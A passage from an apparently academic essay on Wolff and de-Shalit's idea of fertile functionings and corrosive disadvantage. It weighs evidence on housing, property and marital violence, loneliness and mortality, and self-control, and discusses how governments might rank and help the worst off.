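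*Effect of Scattered-Site Housing Using Rent Supplements and Intensive Case Management on Housing Stability Among Homeless Adults With Mental Illness* (Stergiopoulos and colleagues, 2015) reported on 1,198 participants with moderate needs. Over two years, those offered Housing First had stable housing on 63 to 77 per cent of days, depending on the city, compared with 24 to 39 per cent for the others. Yet health-related quality of life improved by almost exactly the same amount in both groups.

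The results were slightly better among 950 people with high needs. *A Multiple-City RCT of Housing First With Assertive Community Treatment for Homeless Canadians With Serious Mental Illness* (Aubry and colleagues, 2016) found that the Housing First group spent 71 per cent of the two years in stable housing, compared with 29 per cent for the comparison group. The Housing First group's quality of life and ability to manage everyday life also improved more during the first year. These last two gains were small, though, and the comparison group had partly caught up by the end of the second year.

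Together with the research on eviction, this is fair evidence for the second asymmetry. Losing a home sent more tenants to hospital, but gaining one did not make homeless people much healthier than those who received the usual services. The comparison is imperfect because most evicted tenants do not have a serious mental illness and the studies measured health differently. Some people in the usual-services group also found homes, which would have reduced the difference between the groups.

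Housing First could also be worthwhile without being very fertile, because it gave people somewhere to live, which is a central functioning in its own right. A government that chose policies only by how far their benefits spread to other functionings would undervalue a policy that achieved its aim.

### Nussbaum's objection

Nussbaum welcomes the idea of fertile functionings in *Creating Capabilities*, but she calls corrosive disadvantage its "flip side", which suggests a symmetry that Wolff and de-Shalit reject. Her own example supports their view. Vasanti's husband abused her, which damaged her health, emotional well-being and relationships. Leaving him ended the abuse, but a loan from SEWA helped her out of the other disadvantages the abuse had caused, by giving her work, friends, self-respect and a way to avoid returning to him.

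She mainly objects that Wolff and de-Shalit do not distinguish clearly enough between functionings and capabilities. She agrees that affiliation is fertile, but asks whether the benefits come from having relationships or from being able to form them. She fears that "alliteration has superseded theoretical clarity". In her own account, access to credit is a fertile capability, and education and owning land can also be fertile.

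The answer also matters to Nussbaum because she thinks governments should generally promote capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?* (Brune 2018) quotes her remark that capability means "opportunity to select". If only functionings were fertile, a government that wanted the further benefits would have a reason to push people into using their capabilities.

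Access to credit is not the best example for Nussbaum's purpose, because Vasanti took out a loan, and most of the benefits Nussbaum lists depended on Vasanti having the money. To show that the capability itself is fertile, we need a case in which a person benefits from having it without using it.

### The argument for functionings

In their reply to Nussbaum, Wolff and de-Shalit continue to describe a fertile functioning as an achievement in one area that is likely to have benefits elsewhere. A defender of that wording could argue as follows:

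1. Benefits to a person's other functionings come only from her actual state, meaning what she does or is.
2. A capability that she does not use is only a possibility, so it produces no such benefits.
3. Therefore, when a capability seems to be fertile, the functioning is what generates the benefits.

The view that using a capability is fertile, rather than merely having it, is persuasive for nourishment. The rich man who fasts is able to eat, but being able to eat does not help him concentrate. A free school lunch helps a hungry pupil to learn only if he eats it. Someone who could easily make friends but has none will have nobody to collect his prescription when he is ill.

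The argument is less convincing when a capability affects how other people behave. A husband may treat his wife better because he knows she could leave, even if she never does. Leaving might bring her poverty and disgrace, so the corresponding functioning need not be fertile. If the threat of leaving always works, nobody carries it out, and a survey of who had left their husbands would not detect its effect.

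### Property and marital violence in Kerala

Nussbaum mentions that owning land can protect a woman from domestic violence and give her a way out, but she cites no figures in that passage. Pradeep Panda and Bina Agarwal provide some in *Marital Violence, Human Development and Women's Property Status in India* (2005). In the Thiruvananthapuram district of Kerala, they surveyed 502 women aged 15 to 49 who were or had been married. They asked the women about violence by their husbands and whether they themselves owned land or a house.

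| What the woman owned | Had suffered physical violence during her marriage (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither land nor a house | 49 |
| Land only | 18 |
| A house only | 10 |
| Both | 7 |

Property also made it easier to leave. Of the 179 women who had suffered physical violence, 43 had left home. Of these 179 women, 71 per cent of those with property had left, compared with 19 per cent of those without. But departures do not explain the figures in the table, because a woman who had left a violent husband still counted as having suffered violence. Most women with property had never suffered any, so they had no need to escape it.

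The survey cannot prove that property protected the women who owned it. Parents who give their daughter a house may also take more care over whom she marries, and a husband who respects his wife may be happier for her to own one. The association remained after Panda and Agarwal controlled for many other differences, including household wealth, education and the husband's drinking. This makes a protective effect more likely, though evidence from a trial or a change in the law would be stronger.

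A defender of functionings could reply that owning a house is itself a functioning, since it is part of a woman's actual control over her environment. That is true, but the house protects her at least partly because of what she could do with it. If the law forbade wives to live apart from their husbands, her title to the house would presumably protect her much less, although she would still own it. We could call being able to leave a functioning too, but then every capability would be a functioning and the argument would be true only by definition.

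The capability can protect the wife without being used, so the second premise is false, even if the protection depends on what her husband believes. He might behave better if he wrongly thought she had somewhere to go, and a house he had never heard of would not deter him. But his belief is not one of her functionings, and it will not usually last long unless she really can leave.

### When capabilities are fertile without being used

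A person can also benefit from a capability by planning around it. The immigrant who can read official letters worries less about missing one, and Ruth could ask her landlord for repairs if the law protected her from eviction, even if she never went to court. A woman who knows she could borrow money in an emergency may accept a better but less secure job. In these cases, the unused capability helps mainly by reducing a risk. Direct benefits, such as the effect of a meal on a child's concentration, more often require the functioning.

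Capabilities and functionings also tend to produce each other. Venkatapuram (2015) writes in *On Health Justice. Some Thoughts and Responses to Critics* that capabilities lead to functionings over people's lives, and that these functionings can lead to more capabilities. For example, a girl who can attend school learns to read by attending, and can then train as a nurse. The question of whether the capability or its use was fertile has no single answer here, because her education depended both on being able to attend and on attending.

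Brune adds that capabilities have an internal and an external side, and that people need both. A skilled bricklayer in a Manila slum cannot build a proper house from plastic sheeting, and someone with plenty of bricks may not know how to lay them. People can also lose abilities if they go too long without a chance to use them. A bricklayer who spends ten years without bricks may no longer be able to lay them well. Some capabilities therefore last only if people use them from time to time, so a government cannot always preserve a capability while ignoring the functioning.

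### What governments should promote

Even if only the functioning is fertile, it does not follow that a government should impose it. Wolff and de-Shalit think that governments can seldom supply more than opportunities. The benefits then depend on how many people use those opportunities. Suppose a city offers a free language course to 1,000 immigrants, and that for every ten who complete it, one finds a job she would not otherwise have found. If 300 complete the course, it produces 30 jobs. If the city adds a crèche and 600 complete the course, it produces 60, provided it helps the additional 300 as much as the first 300. The crèche makes the opportunity more genuine, and the city gains 30 more jobs without forcing anyone to attend.

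Children are an exception. Venkatapuram notes that for children and dependent adults, the capability approach aims at achievements as well as capabilities. A seven-year-old who is free to learn to read but never does will have fewer options as an adult, and she is too young for us to treat not learning as her choice.

The power to leave a marriage calls for the opposite policy. A government should make sure women can leave, through property rights, refuges and fair divorce laws, but it has no reason to want more of them to go. If it judged these measures by how many women used them, it might close a refuge because half the beds were empty, even though some husbands behaved better because the refuge was there.

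Affiliation, which Nussbaum asked about, is probably fertile both as a capability and in its use. A widow may feel safer because she knows her neighbours would help if she asked. But if she never speaks to them, they may not notice when she falls ill.

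## Is affiliation fertile? The evidence

Affiliation is Wolff and de-Shalit's main candidate for a fertile functioning. In *De-clustering Disadvantage*, the eighth chapter of their book, they found strong evidence that it is very fertile. Six years later, in their reply to Nussbaum, they wrote more cautiously that they had "speculated" that having friends and a supportive network would bring other benefits. Researchers have since tested for several of these benefits, with mixed results.

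### What the interviewees said

Many of the people Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed thought of affiliation as a kind of immunisation. In their experience, people who felt they belonged coped better with threats to their other functionings, and were more hopeful and more confident in dealing with officials. Some benefits were practical. A volunteer who worked with disabled people said that those without friends had nobody to look after them when they needed it. An adviser in one of the poorest neighbourhoods in Britain called its church, clubs and bingo halls a lifeline, because they gave people somewhere to go and others in the same position to talk to.

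Two women who volunteered in poor parts of Jerusalem compared a neighbourhood that had a sense of community with one that did not. Residents of the first were more positive about their chances of escaping poverty and felt more in control. Wolff and de-Shalit explain in a note that most of these residents had come from the same country and shared a language, which probably accounts for the difference in affiliation. But immigrants from that country may also have arrived with more schooling or found work more easily, which would make them hopeful whatever their neighbours were like.

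Interviews like these are useful for suggesting how affiliation might help, but they are much weaker evidence that it does, since hopeful people may be more likely to join clubs. Social workers also rarely meet lonely people who are managing well.

One interviewee's story comes closer to showing cause and effect. He grew up in a London slum in the late 1940s, in a very poor family whose neighbours helped one another. The government then demolished the slum and offered the residents new housing. The community broke up, which he said left his family homeless and unemployed. The family's later troubles cannot have caused the demolition. But the demolition also took away their home and may have moved them further from work, so we cannot tell how much harm the loss of their neighbours did. Other families may have moved at the same time and done well.

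Liz Richardson and Katherine Mumford, who studied neighbourhoods in Manchester and Newcastle, describe how such a decline can happen. When a community weakens, residents find it harder to enforce shared rules of behaviour. Antisocial behaviour increases, drug dealers move in, and people leave or worry that their neighbours will. A loss of affiliation could plausibly threaten people's homes and their control over their environment in this way, though the closure of a large local employer could start the same decline.

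### A heat wave and missile attacks

In July 1995, a heat wave killed more than 700 people in Chicago. In *Heat Wave* (2002), the sociologist Eric Klinenberg compared two neighbouring districts, North Lawndale and South Lawndale. Both were poor and had many old people living alone, but the death rate was about ten times as high in North Lawndale. Old people there feared crime and stayed indoors, whereas South Lawndale's busy streets and shops drew its old people outside. Wolff and de-Shalit add that living with others or regular visits from friends and family kept people alive in equally poor neighbourhoods.

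Company could save a life in a heat wave because a visitor can notice that someone is confused from the heat and take her somewhere cooler or call an ambulance. But frail people are more likely both to die in a heat wave and to have stopped going out, so some of the difference in deaths between people with and without company may reflect their health. Wolff and de-Shalit also count safe places to go, such as air-conditioned cafés and stores, as aspects of affiliation. This seems too generous. An air-conditioned shop cools people whether or not they have social ties, and many people stayed away from such places because they feared assault, which belongs under bodily integrity.

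Their other study of people in danger took place in Israel. In the months before the withdrawal from the Gaza Strip in August 2005, and afterwards, militants fired hundreds of missiles at nearby towns and kibbutzim. The missiles rarely killed anyone, but they badly damaged houses, and residents lived in constant fear. Orit Nuttman-Shwartz and Rachel Dekel, lecturers in social work, interviewed about 180 people in a town and a kibbutz. Some had become depressed, while others saw themselves as strong because they had coped. Feeling affiliated to their community was the only variable that predicted who would cope.

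Residents with and without friends faced the same missiles, so differences in danger are unlikely to explain the result. The direction of causation is less clear. Those who coped described their attachment to the place in even stronger terms afterwards, so coping may have strengthened their sense of belonging. Depression can also make people feel cut off from neighbours who would help them. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to know how attached people felt before the attacks. The study was also unpublished when Wolff and de-Shalit reported it.

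### Loneliness and early death

The most dramatic figures in the chapter come from a study of Israelis who were seventy in 1990. By 2002, 61 per cent of those who had felt lonely at seventy had died, compared with 29 per cent of those who had not felt lonely. Wolff and de-Shalit cite only a report in the newspaper *Haaretz*, and they give no figures that account for people's initial health.

Differences in health could produce a gap of this size even if loneliness harmed nobody. Suppose that 80 of every 100 lonely people were already in poor health at seventy, compared with 20 of every 100 others, and that 70 per cent of people in poor health died within twelve years, compared with 20 per cent of people in good health, whether or not they were lonely. Then 60 per cent of the lonely people and 30 per cent of the others would die within twelve years.

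Stessman, Rottenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Loneliness, health, and longevity*, followed people in Jerusalem who were born in 1920 and 1921. This may well be the study already discussed. Of the 340 participants aged 70 who were not depressed, 28 per cent were lonely. Once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, loneliness did not predict death at any age between 70 and 90, or a later decline in memory, mood or the ability to manage everyday tasks. Including the depressed participants made no difference.

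This seriously weakens the newspaper figures as evidence that loneliness kills, but it does not settle the matter. Stessman and colleagues counted people as lonely even if they said they "rarely" felt so, which may have hidden an effect on those who were lonely most of the time. Loneliness might also have damaged some people's health before they were seventy, and adjusting for their health would then leave part of that harm out of the estimate.

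Larger collections of studies do find a connection. *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010) combined 148 studies with 308,849 participants, followed for an average of seven and a half years. People with stronger social relationships had 1.5 times the odds of surviving. The difference in survival rates is smaller than this may suggest, because odds are not probabilities. On average, 29 per cent of participants died during a study. If half of them had strong relationships and half had weak ones, this odds ratio would mean that about 75 per cent of the first group survived, compared with about 67 per cent of the second.

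The size of the association depended on what the researchers measured. Each odds ratio below is the odds of survival for people with more of one kind of connection, divided by the odds for people with less of it.

| Kind of connection | Odds ratio for survival | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Living with others | 1.19 | 0.99 to 1.44 |
| Receiving support | 1.22 | 0.91 to 1.63 |
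| Being married | 1.33 | 1.20 to 1.48 |
| Believing that support is available | 1.35 | 1.22 to 1.49 |
| Not being lonely | 1.45 | 1.08 to 1.94 |
| Having a larger social network | 1.45 | 1.32 to 1.59 |
| Taking part in several kinds of relationship | 1.52 | 1.36 to 1.69 |
| Scoring high on a single measure that combines, for example, marriage, network size and participation | 1.91 | 1.63 to 2.23 |

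The figures for support bear on Nussbaum's question about capabilities. People who believed they could get help were more likely to survive, whereas the estimate for people who actually received help is too uncertain to rule out no effect. People mostly receive help when they are ill, which could hide its benefit. Still, the difference fits the idea that friends protect a person partly because she could call on them.

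Holt-Lunstad and colleagues argue that illness does not explain the whole association, because most studies recruited people from the general population and the results did not depend on participants' initial health. They admit that causation is hard to establish, since researchers cannot randomly assign people to be isolated or married. They also compare the size of the association with those for well-established risks such as smoking. That comparison concerns how strongly relationships predict death, and there is far better evidence that smoking causes death than that a lack of relationships does.

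Holt-Lunstad later led a second meta-analysis, of 70 studies and 3.4 million people. *Public health nurses for case finding, assessment and referral* reports its findings that isolation raised the risk of death by 29 per cent, loneliness by 26 per cent and living alone by 32 per cent. The link was stronger in samples with an average age below 65, according to the German review *Loneliness as health risk*. This may partly explain why the Jerusalem study found no link among people over 70.

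The World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection published its own report in 2025. The accompanying WHO news release, *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), reports that loneliness affects one person in six worldwide and is "linked to" more than 871,000 deaths a year. On the Commission's own page, WHO makes the stronger claim that loneliness "accounts for" about that many. The difference matters because lonely people may die earlier than others for many reasons, and ending loneliness would prevent those deaths only if loneliness itself shortens lives.

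### Genes and siblings

Researchers have recently tried to separate the effects of loneliness from those of its causes and of other factors that accompany it. In *Observational and genetic evidence disagree on the association between loneliness and risk of multiple diseases* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Liang, Zhou and colleagues used data on 476,100 people in the UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older Britons. Over about twelve years, lonely people were more likely to develop 30 of the 56 diseases examined, including heart disease, type 2 diabetes and depression. But lonely people also differed in other ways. For example, 18 per cent of them smoked, compared with 10 per cent of the rest.

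They then used Mendelian randomisation, which relies on the fact that people inherit their genes from their parents more or less at random. Some genetic variants are slightly more common among lonely people, so if loneliness causes heart disease, people with more of these variants should have more heart disease. The variants play the same role as the strict and lenient judges in the research on eviction. The method works only if the variants affect heart disease through loneliness and not in any other way.

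Of the 30 diseases, 26 had suitable genetic data. For 20 of them, including heart disease, stroke and type 2 diabetes, Liang and colleagues found little genetic evidence that loneliness was a cause. The six exceptions were depression, asthma, sleep apnoea, substance abuse, hearing loss and an underactive thyroid. They conclude that loneliness may mostly be a sign that someone is at risk of disease rather than a cause of it.

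Some of the exceptions look odd. It is easier to see how hearing loss could cause loneliness than how loneliness could cause hearing loss, though the analysis found no effect of hearing loss on loneliness. A genetic variant that causes loneliness could also contribute to depression by another route, such as making people anxious. So even positive genetic results are not decisive on their own.

In *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health*, Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues (2026) therefore combined three methods with different weaknesses. Using the same Biobank, they compared lonely people with others, compared siblings with each other, and analysed genetic data. Siblings share a childhood home and many of their genes, so if the lonelier of two sisters is in worse health, their parents' poverty is unlikely to be the reason. Hilliard and colleagues also distinguished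 loneliness, which is a feeling, from isolation, which they measured by how often people had visits from friends and family and how many people they lived with. The two were only weakly correlated (0.13).

All three methods suggested that loneliness leads to depression and self-harm and makes people less happy. Isolation also seemed to make people less happy and their lives less meaningful, but had no consistent effect on depression. Depression also appeared to cause loneliness, which Liang and colleagues had not found, so the two may make each other worse.

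The results for physical health were weaker. Loneliness was no longer linked to stroke or type 2 diabetes once Hilliard and colleagues allowed for disability or childhood hardship. Lonely people were more likely to have at least two illnesses, but this count includes mental illnesses, which may explain the result. Lonelier people died earlier, even when compared with their own siblings, and so did more isolated people. The genetic estimates for death were too imprecise to count as evidence for or against an effect.

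Loneliness may still harm the heart, since many of the estimates are compatible with a real effect. Wolff and de-Shalit's best-known claim about affiliation is that it keeps people alive, which agrees with what Marmot and Wilkinson report about social networks. Given these findings, there is now better evidence that affiliation prevents depression than that it prolongs life.

### Trials of company and support

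Governments need to know whether giving people more company helps them, and a trial can test this. One of the largest, ENRICHD, recruited nearly 2,500 Americans who had just had a heart attack and were depressed, had little social support, or both. Half of them received cognitive behavioural therapy, which aimed to relieve depression and help them build better relationships. The results, published in 2003, showed that depression and relationships both improved modestly. But after an average of 29 months, patients who had received therapy were just as likely as the others to have died or had another heart attack.

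This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes to save lives through affiliation, though the therapy may have improved people's relationships too little to affect their hearts. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues point out that most trials have offered support from strangers, whereas the studies in their meta-analysis were almost entirely about existing relationships. They expect governments to do better by helping people draw on the friends and relatives they already have, except where those relationships are missing or harmful.

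Strangers can still improve people's mood. In a trial by Maninder Kahlon and colleagues (2021), young volunteers with brief training telephoned adults who were receiving meals at home in Texas during the pandemic. After four weeks, those who received calls were less lonely, anxious and depressed than those who did not. The trial had only 240 participants and does not show what happened after the calls stopped, but its results agree with those from the studies of siblings and genes.

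Wolff and de-Shalit recommend longer-lasting measures, such as clubs, community centres and local shops. They also suggest that governments subsidise, but not run, associations that would otherwise exist only for people who can pay. These proposals are sensible, but a club helps only those who attend, and the loneliest people may be the least likely to attend.

### Friends who are better off

Social ties may also help people find work and earn more. In *Social capital I*, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2022) used data on 21 billion Facebook friendships in the United States to measure how many of poorer people's friends had above-average incomes or social status. Children from poor families earned more as adults if they grew up in counties with more friendships between rich and poor. If poor children grew up in places where such friendships were as common as they are for the average child of well-off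 parents, their adult incomes would be about 20 per cent higher.

The other kinds of connection they measured mattered much less. Poor children did not have much better prospects in places where people's friends tended to know one another, or where more people volunteered. This is a difficulty for Wolff and de-Shalit, whose interviewees praised this sort of close community. People in a neighbourhood where everyone is poor may give one another a great deal of comfort and help, but few of them will hear about a well-paid job.

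The study compares places, and a county with many friendships across social classes may also have better schools or more employers. The best evidence that connections themselves matter comes from experiments on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. The site randomly varied the contacts it suggested to more than 20 million users. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022), by Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues, found that fairly distant acquaintances did more than close contacts to help people change jobs.

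Connections of this kind can clearly be fertile, but an acquaintance on LinkedIn offers little sense of belonging. Wolff and de-Shalit use "affiliation" for both useful contacts and belonging, though time spent on one may leave less for the other. A policy to help people find work would introduce them to strangers in other occupations, while a policy to relieve depression would help them see more of their friends.

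### Ties that hold people back

Some relationships make people's lives worse. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues note that bad relationships are associated with a higher risk of death, and that the effects of marriage depend on its quality. Most of the studies they combined did not measure whether people's relationships were good, so they suspect that good relationships are more beneficial than the average effect they found. By the same reasoning, a government that simply increased how many relationships people have might achieve less than that average effect.

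Gangs are an extreme case, because they can offer friendship, respect and a sense of being needed, the same benefits that Wolff and de-Shalit's interviewees described. In 1993, Terence Thornberry and colleagues, who had repeatedly interviewed teenage boys in Rochester, New York, reported that gang members committed more crime while they belonged to a gang than before they joined or after they left. This compares the same boys at different times, so gangs probably don't just attract boys who would have offended as much anyway. For these boys, belonging to a gang led to crime, and a conviction can be very corrosive.

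Someone who thinks affiliation is fertile could reply that a gang does not offer real affiliation, because its members do not truly respect one another. This may be true of some gangs. But if we count a relationship as affiliation only when it benefits people, the claim that affiliation is fertile becomes true by definition and gives a government no guidance.

Leah's case is harder because her place in her family secures her shelter but limits her education and her control over her own life. More affiliation of the same kind would limit both further. She would gain more from a friend or study group outside the family, especially one her father could accept, because she would then have someone else to rely on if he disapproved of what she did.

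Before strengthening a community, a government should ask what people have to do to stay in it and what happens to those who leave. Funding clubs and advice centres that are open to everyone is safer than giving money to a community's leaders, who might use it to increase their control over women like Leah.

### Self-control as a second candidate

In the abstract of their reply to Nussbaum, Wolff and de-Shalit mention self-control as another functioning that researchers increasingly regard as fertile. Much of the support for this comes from a study of about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Researchers, parents, teachers and the children themselves rated the children's self-control between the ages of three and eleven. In *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety*, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues (2011) reported that those with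 less self-control as children had worse health, less money and more criminal convictions at 32, even after allowing for intelligence and their parents' social class. Of the fifth with the least self-control, 43 per cent had a conviction, compared with 13 per cent of the fifth with the most.

Moffitt and colleagues also studied non-identical British twins. The twin with less self-control at five was more likely to be smoking, doing badly at school and behaving antisocially at twelve. Family background is therefore unlikely to explain everything, but such twins share only about half of the genes that vary between people, and parents and teachers may treat them differently.

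Other research gives more reason for doubt. In a famous test, a young child can eat one marshmallow at once or wait and receive two. Early studies found that children who waited longer did much better as teenagers. In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan (2018) repeated the analysis with a larger and more varied group. The association with later achievement was half as large, and it shrank by a further two thirds once they controlled for family background, early ability and the home environment. Waiting may partly be a sign of a secure home, since a child whose family often runs out of food has good reason to eat the first marshmallow.

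Evidence from a trial is more encouraging. In the 1980s, researchers in Montreal gave disruptive boys from poor neighbourhoods two years of training in self-control and social skills, and advised their parents. Yann Algan and colleagues (2022) followed the boys into middle age. Those who received the training finished more schooling, committed fewer crimes and later earned about 20 per cent more on average. They were also more likely to belong to social groups and to marry. The training improved several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the benefit came from self-control and how much from getting on better with others. This may not matter much to a government, which can offer the whole programme.

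### Where the case is strong

Protection against depression is the best-supported benefit of affiliation, because sibling comparisons, genetic data and a small trial all support it. A government that reduced loneliness could reasonably expect people's mental health to improve, but it should not promise less heart disease or diabetes. The evidence that affiliation lengthens life is weaker than the evidence for depression but stronger than that for heart disease or diabetes. Company probably saves lives in emergencies such as heat waves, and the sibling comparisons suggest a benefit over many years, but the largest trial did not find one.

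The evidence suggests that acquaintances in different circumstances help people more with work and income than a close community does. The claim that affiliation helps people keep their homes still rests mainly on interviews and local studies. Self-control probably helps people to learn and to earn money, though nobody has cleanly separated its effect from those of social skills or a stable home.

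This evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in *Disadvantage*, namely that some kinds of affiliation are fertile for some functionings. A government therefore has to choose which kind to encourage. It can also help lonely people without waiting for proof of wider benefits, because belonging was one of the six functionings that Wolff and de-Shalit's interviewees considered most important in their own right.

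## Choosing what to secure first

A government that spends money on community centres can't spend it on clinics, so it has to choose which functionings to supply as well as how to supply each one. Wolff and de-Shalit want governments to prevent corrosive disadvantages and to secure fertile functionings and their preconditions. Both steps should help break up clusters of disadvantage. Wolff and de-Shalit call this de-clustering, and they want it to continue until nobody can say who is worst off.

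A government has to know who is in a cluster before it can break the cluster up, which brings back the indexing problem of how to compare people who do badly in different respects.

### Why each ministry cannot just help its own worst off

A government could avoid the problem by never making the comparison. The health ministry would help the sickest people, the education ministry would help those who learn least, and nobody would have to decide which group was worse off overall. Wolff and de-Shalit call this "sectoral justice" and think it suits much of what governments do.

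But one ministry's decisions often create work for another. An activist told Wolff and de-Shalit that a workfare scheme had forced single mothers to take jobs. The mothers could not afford proper child care, so they left their infants with illegal minders, who often looked after as many as ten children each. Schools would later have to teach children who had received too little attention. Some decisions made outside welfare ministries also redistribute a great deal. High inflation, for example, helps people with mortgages and hurts people with savings.

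Ministries could deal with some of this by cooperating, but they would still need a way to divide the budget. Setting an adequate level for each functioning and trying to bring everyone up to it gives poor guidance when money is short. Suppose the adequate level of health is 50, and the same sum could raise either one person from 49 to 50 or ten people from 10 to 40. If only crossing the threshold counts, the government should help the one person. If progress below the threshold also counts, the government must weigh progress in health against progress in education, which the thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

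The choice of measure can change who receives help. Pratt and Hyder point out that researchers who define the worst off by health alone would include countries such as Angola and Gabon, which have poor health but considerable wealth. A measure based on income would give these countries less priority. Politics also affects who counts as worst off. Ortiz-Escobar and colleagues note that it is hard to get disabled people recognised as one of Colombia's worst-off groups, partly because the priorities after the 2016 peace agreement include direct victims of the armed conflict.

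### Scoring a decathlon

Wolff and de-Shalit compare the problem to scoring a decathlon. Sprinting and shot-putting have no natural common unit, yet officials still rank decathletes. Suppose Geoff is an expert shot-putter, but Daley is far better at the other nine events. An enthusiast could give the shot so much weight that Geoff won, but hardly anyone would accept that weighting. We can therefore be confident that Daley is the better all-round athlete without knowing the correct weights. Wolff and de-Shalit admit that the analogy is imperfect, because decathlon points reflect how many athletes have achieved a given result, and we cannot use such statistics to judge how bad it is to be ill.

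The same reasoning applies to a city trader who does well in everything except play and an unemployed man who does badly in most things. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trader scores 5 out of 100 for play and 90 for everything else, while the unemployed man scores 20 for everything. The unemployed man has the higher overall score only if play receives more than 82 per cent of the total weight.

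Wolff and de-Shalit call a ranking "weighting sensitive" to the degree that it changes when the weights change. They suggest that a government divide the population into, say, fifty groups and assess a representative person from each. It would then consult the public and experts, collect perhaps twenty proposals for weighting the functionings, and rank the groups under each proposal. If the same ten groups were nearly always in the bottom quarter, the government could help them first without deciding whether one kind of disadvantage is worse than another.

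A lot depends on how the government divides people into groups. Pratt and Hyder imagine two countries with a life expectancy of 50. In one, most people can expect to live to 50. In the other, three quarters of the population have a life expectancy of 40 and the rest have one of 80. Using a single representative person for each country would make the two look alike and hide the people who most need help. A representative pensioner could hide poor pensioners in the same way.

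The bottom of the ranking will be stable if people largely agree on the weights, or if disadvantages cluster. Someone who is ill, isolated and badly housed ranks low whichever of the three matters most. This justifies a shortcut that Wolff and de-Shalit call the pragmatic method: looking for people who do badly on several of the six most important functionings. They concede that it will miss people who do very badly on several less important ones. It will also identify fewer people where clustering is weak, as it was among the older Swedes in Heap and colleagues' survey.

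### Until nobody is clearly worst off

Suppose instead that the ranking changes with every set of weights, so that groups near the top of one list fall near the bottom of another. Wolff and de-Shalit would conclude that the society is reasonably equal, just as decathletes are evenly matched if every change in the scoring produces a different winner. De-clustering aims at this result. People used to doing well in everything would find others overtaking them in some respects, which is one reason Wolff and de-Shalit consider their theory radical.

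A ranking does not show how far apart people are. Two societies could have identical rankings for nutrition even if the worst-fed people in one eat a slightly smaller variety of vegetables than everyone else, while those in the other are malnourished. A search for clusters of disadvantage would also miss someone who does terribly in one respect without this affecting the rest of her life. Wolff and de-Shalit therefore want governments to record absolute levels as well as ranks.

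Absolute levels also matter because a government could de-cluster disadvantage in undesirable ways. It could destroy the advantages of the better off without benefiting anyone. It could also give each disadvantaged group a different functioning, chosen because it had no wider benefits, which would make it harder to say which group was worst off. This might de-cluster disadvantage more effectively than supplying fertile functionings, because a fertile functioning raises people in several respects at once and may leave another group at the bottom.

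Wolff and de-Shalit concede this, but reply that governments should also raise absolute levels and use money efficiently. They add that no programme is likely to improve a very disadvantaged person's life in every respect, and that governments usually supply fertile functionings to everyone. These replies are reasonable, but they make de-clustering seem more useful as a sign of success than as a target. The main reason to secure a fertile functioning is then that it makes badly off people much better off, whether or not it becomes harder to say who is worst off.

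Advantages cluster too, and Wolff and de-Shalit do not want to separate all of them. Educated people tend to earn more, but a society could arrange for education to have less effect on pay. Education also helps people fulfil themselves, which Wolff and de-Shalit regard as part of being educated. A government that broke this connection would destroy some of what makes education valuable.

### A worked example

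Once a government knows whom to help, it has to compare programmes. In an example with invented numbers, a town can afford one of two programmes for its worst-off residents, one that gives them 10 units of affiliation or one that gives them 12 units of health. Each unit of affiliation adds 0.3 units of health and 0.2 of employment. Each unit of employment adds 0.1 of affiliation and 0.2 of health, and each unit of health adds 0.2 of employment.

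The affiliation programme first adds 3 units of health (10 × 0.3) and 2 of employment (10 × 0.2). The extra health then adds 0.6 units of employment, while the extra employment adds 0.2 of affiliation and 0.4 of health. These gains have further effects, which become smaller each time. If A, H and E are the final gains in affiliation, health and employment, we can find them by solving three equations:

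A = 10 + 0.1E

H = 0.3A + 0.2E

E = 0.2A + 0.2H

For the health programme, we remove the 10 from the first equation and add 12 to the second.

| Programme | Affiliation | Health | Employment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units of affiliation | 10.3 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 16.7 |
| 12 units of health | 0.3 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 15.4 |
| 10 units of affiliation, with affiliation's effects halved | 10.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 13.3 |
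| 12 units of health, with affiliation's effects halved | 0.3 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 15.3 |

(One row does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The affiliation programme ends with more even though it starts with less. But the final order reverses if affiliation's two effects are just a fifth smaller than the town assumed. A town could easily make an error of that size, because the evidence that affiliation improves physical health is so uncertain.

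Adding up the effects also assumes a common scale, on which a unit of health is worth the same as a unit of affiliation or employment. Wolff and de-Shalit reject such a scale. Without it, the first two rows show only that the affiliation programme does much more for affiliation, slightly more for employment and much less for health. If each unit of health counted for 15 per cent more than a unit of anything else, the health programme would have the higher total even on the original figures. So a town that knew all the effects exactly would still have to decide how much weight to give health.

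### Skills that make later help more effective

The example assumes that a unit of help has the same effect on everyone, whatever help they have already had. Cunha and Heckman (2007), in *The Technology of Skill Formation*, offer an economic model of childhood that drops this assumption. A child's skills at the next stage depend on her parents' characteristics (h), her present skills (θₜ) and what others now invest in her (Iₜ):

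θₜ₊₁ = fₜ(h, θₜ, Iₜ)

Cunha and Heckman's model has two central features. The first, self-productivity, is that skills at one stage increase skills at the next. This includes effects of one kind of skill on another, which closely resemble those of a fertile functioning. For example, a child who feels secure explores more and so learns more. The second, dynamic complementarity, is that skills make later investment more productive. A child who can already read, for instance, gains more from a year of history lessons.

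To study timing, Cunha and Heckman divide childhood into an early and a late period, and combine the investments in each (I₁ and I₂) as follows:

[γI₁^φ + (1 − γ)I₂^φ]^(1/φ)

Here γ is the weight of early investment, and φ measures how easily late investment can replace it. If φ is 1, the two are perfect substitutes. The lower φ is, the harder it is to make up for early neglect.

Suppose that the two periods have equal weight. As φ approaches 0, the formula becomes √(I₁ × I₂). Suppose also that one teenager received 2 units of early investment and another received 8, and that late investment in each rises from 2 units to 8. The first teenager's result rises from 2 to 4 and the second's from 4 to 8, so the same help does twice as much for the teenager who was already ahead. If φ were 1, both would gain 3.

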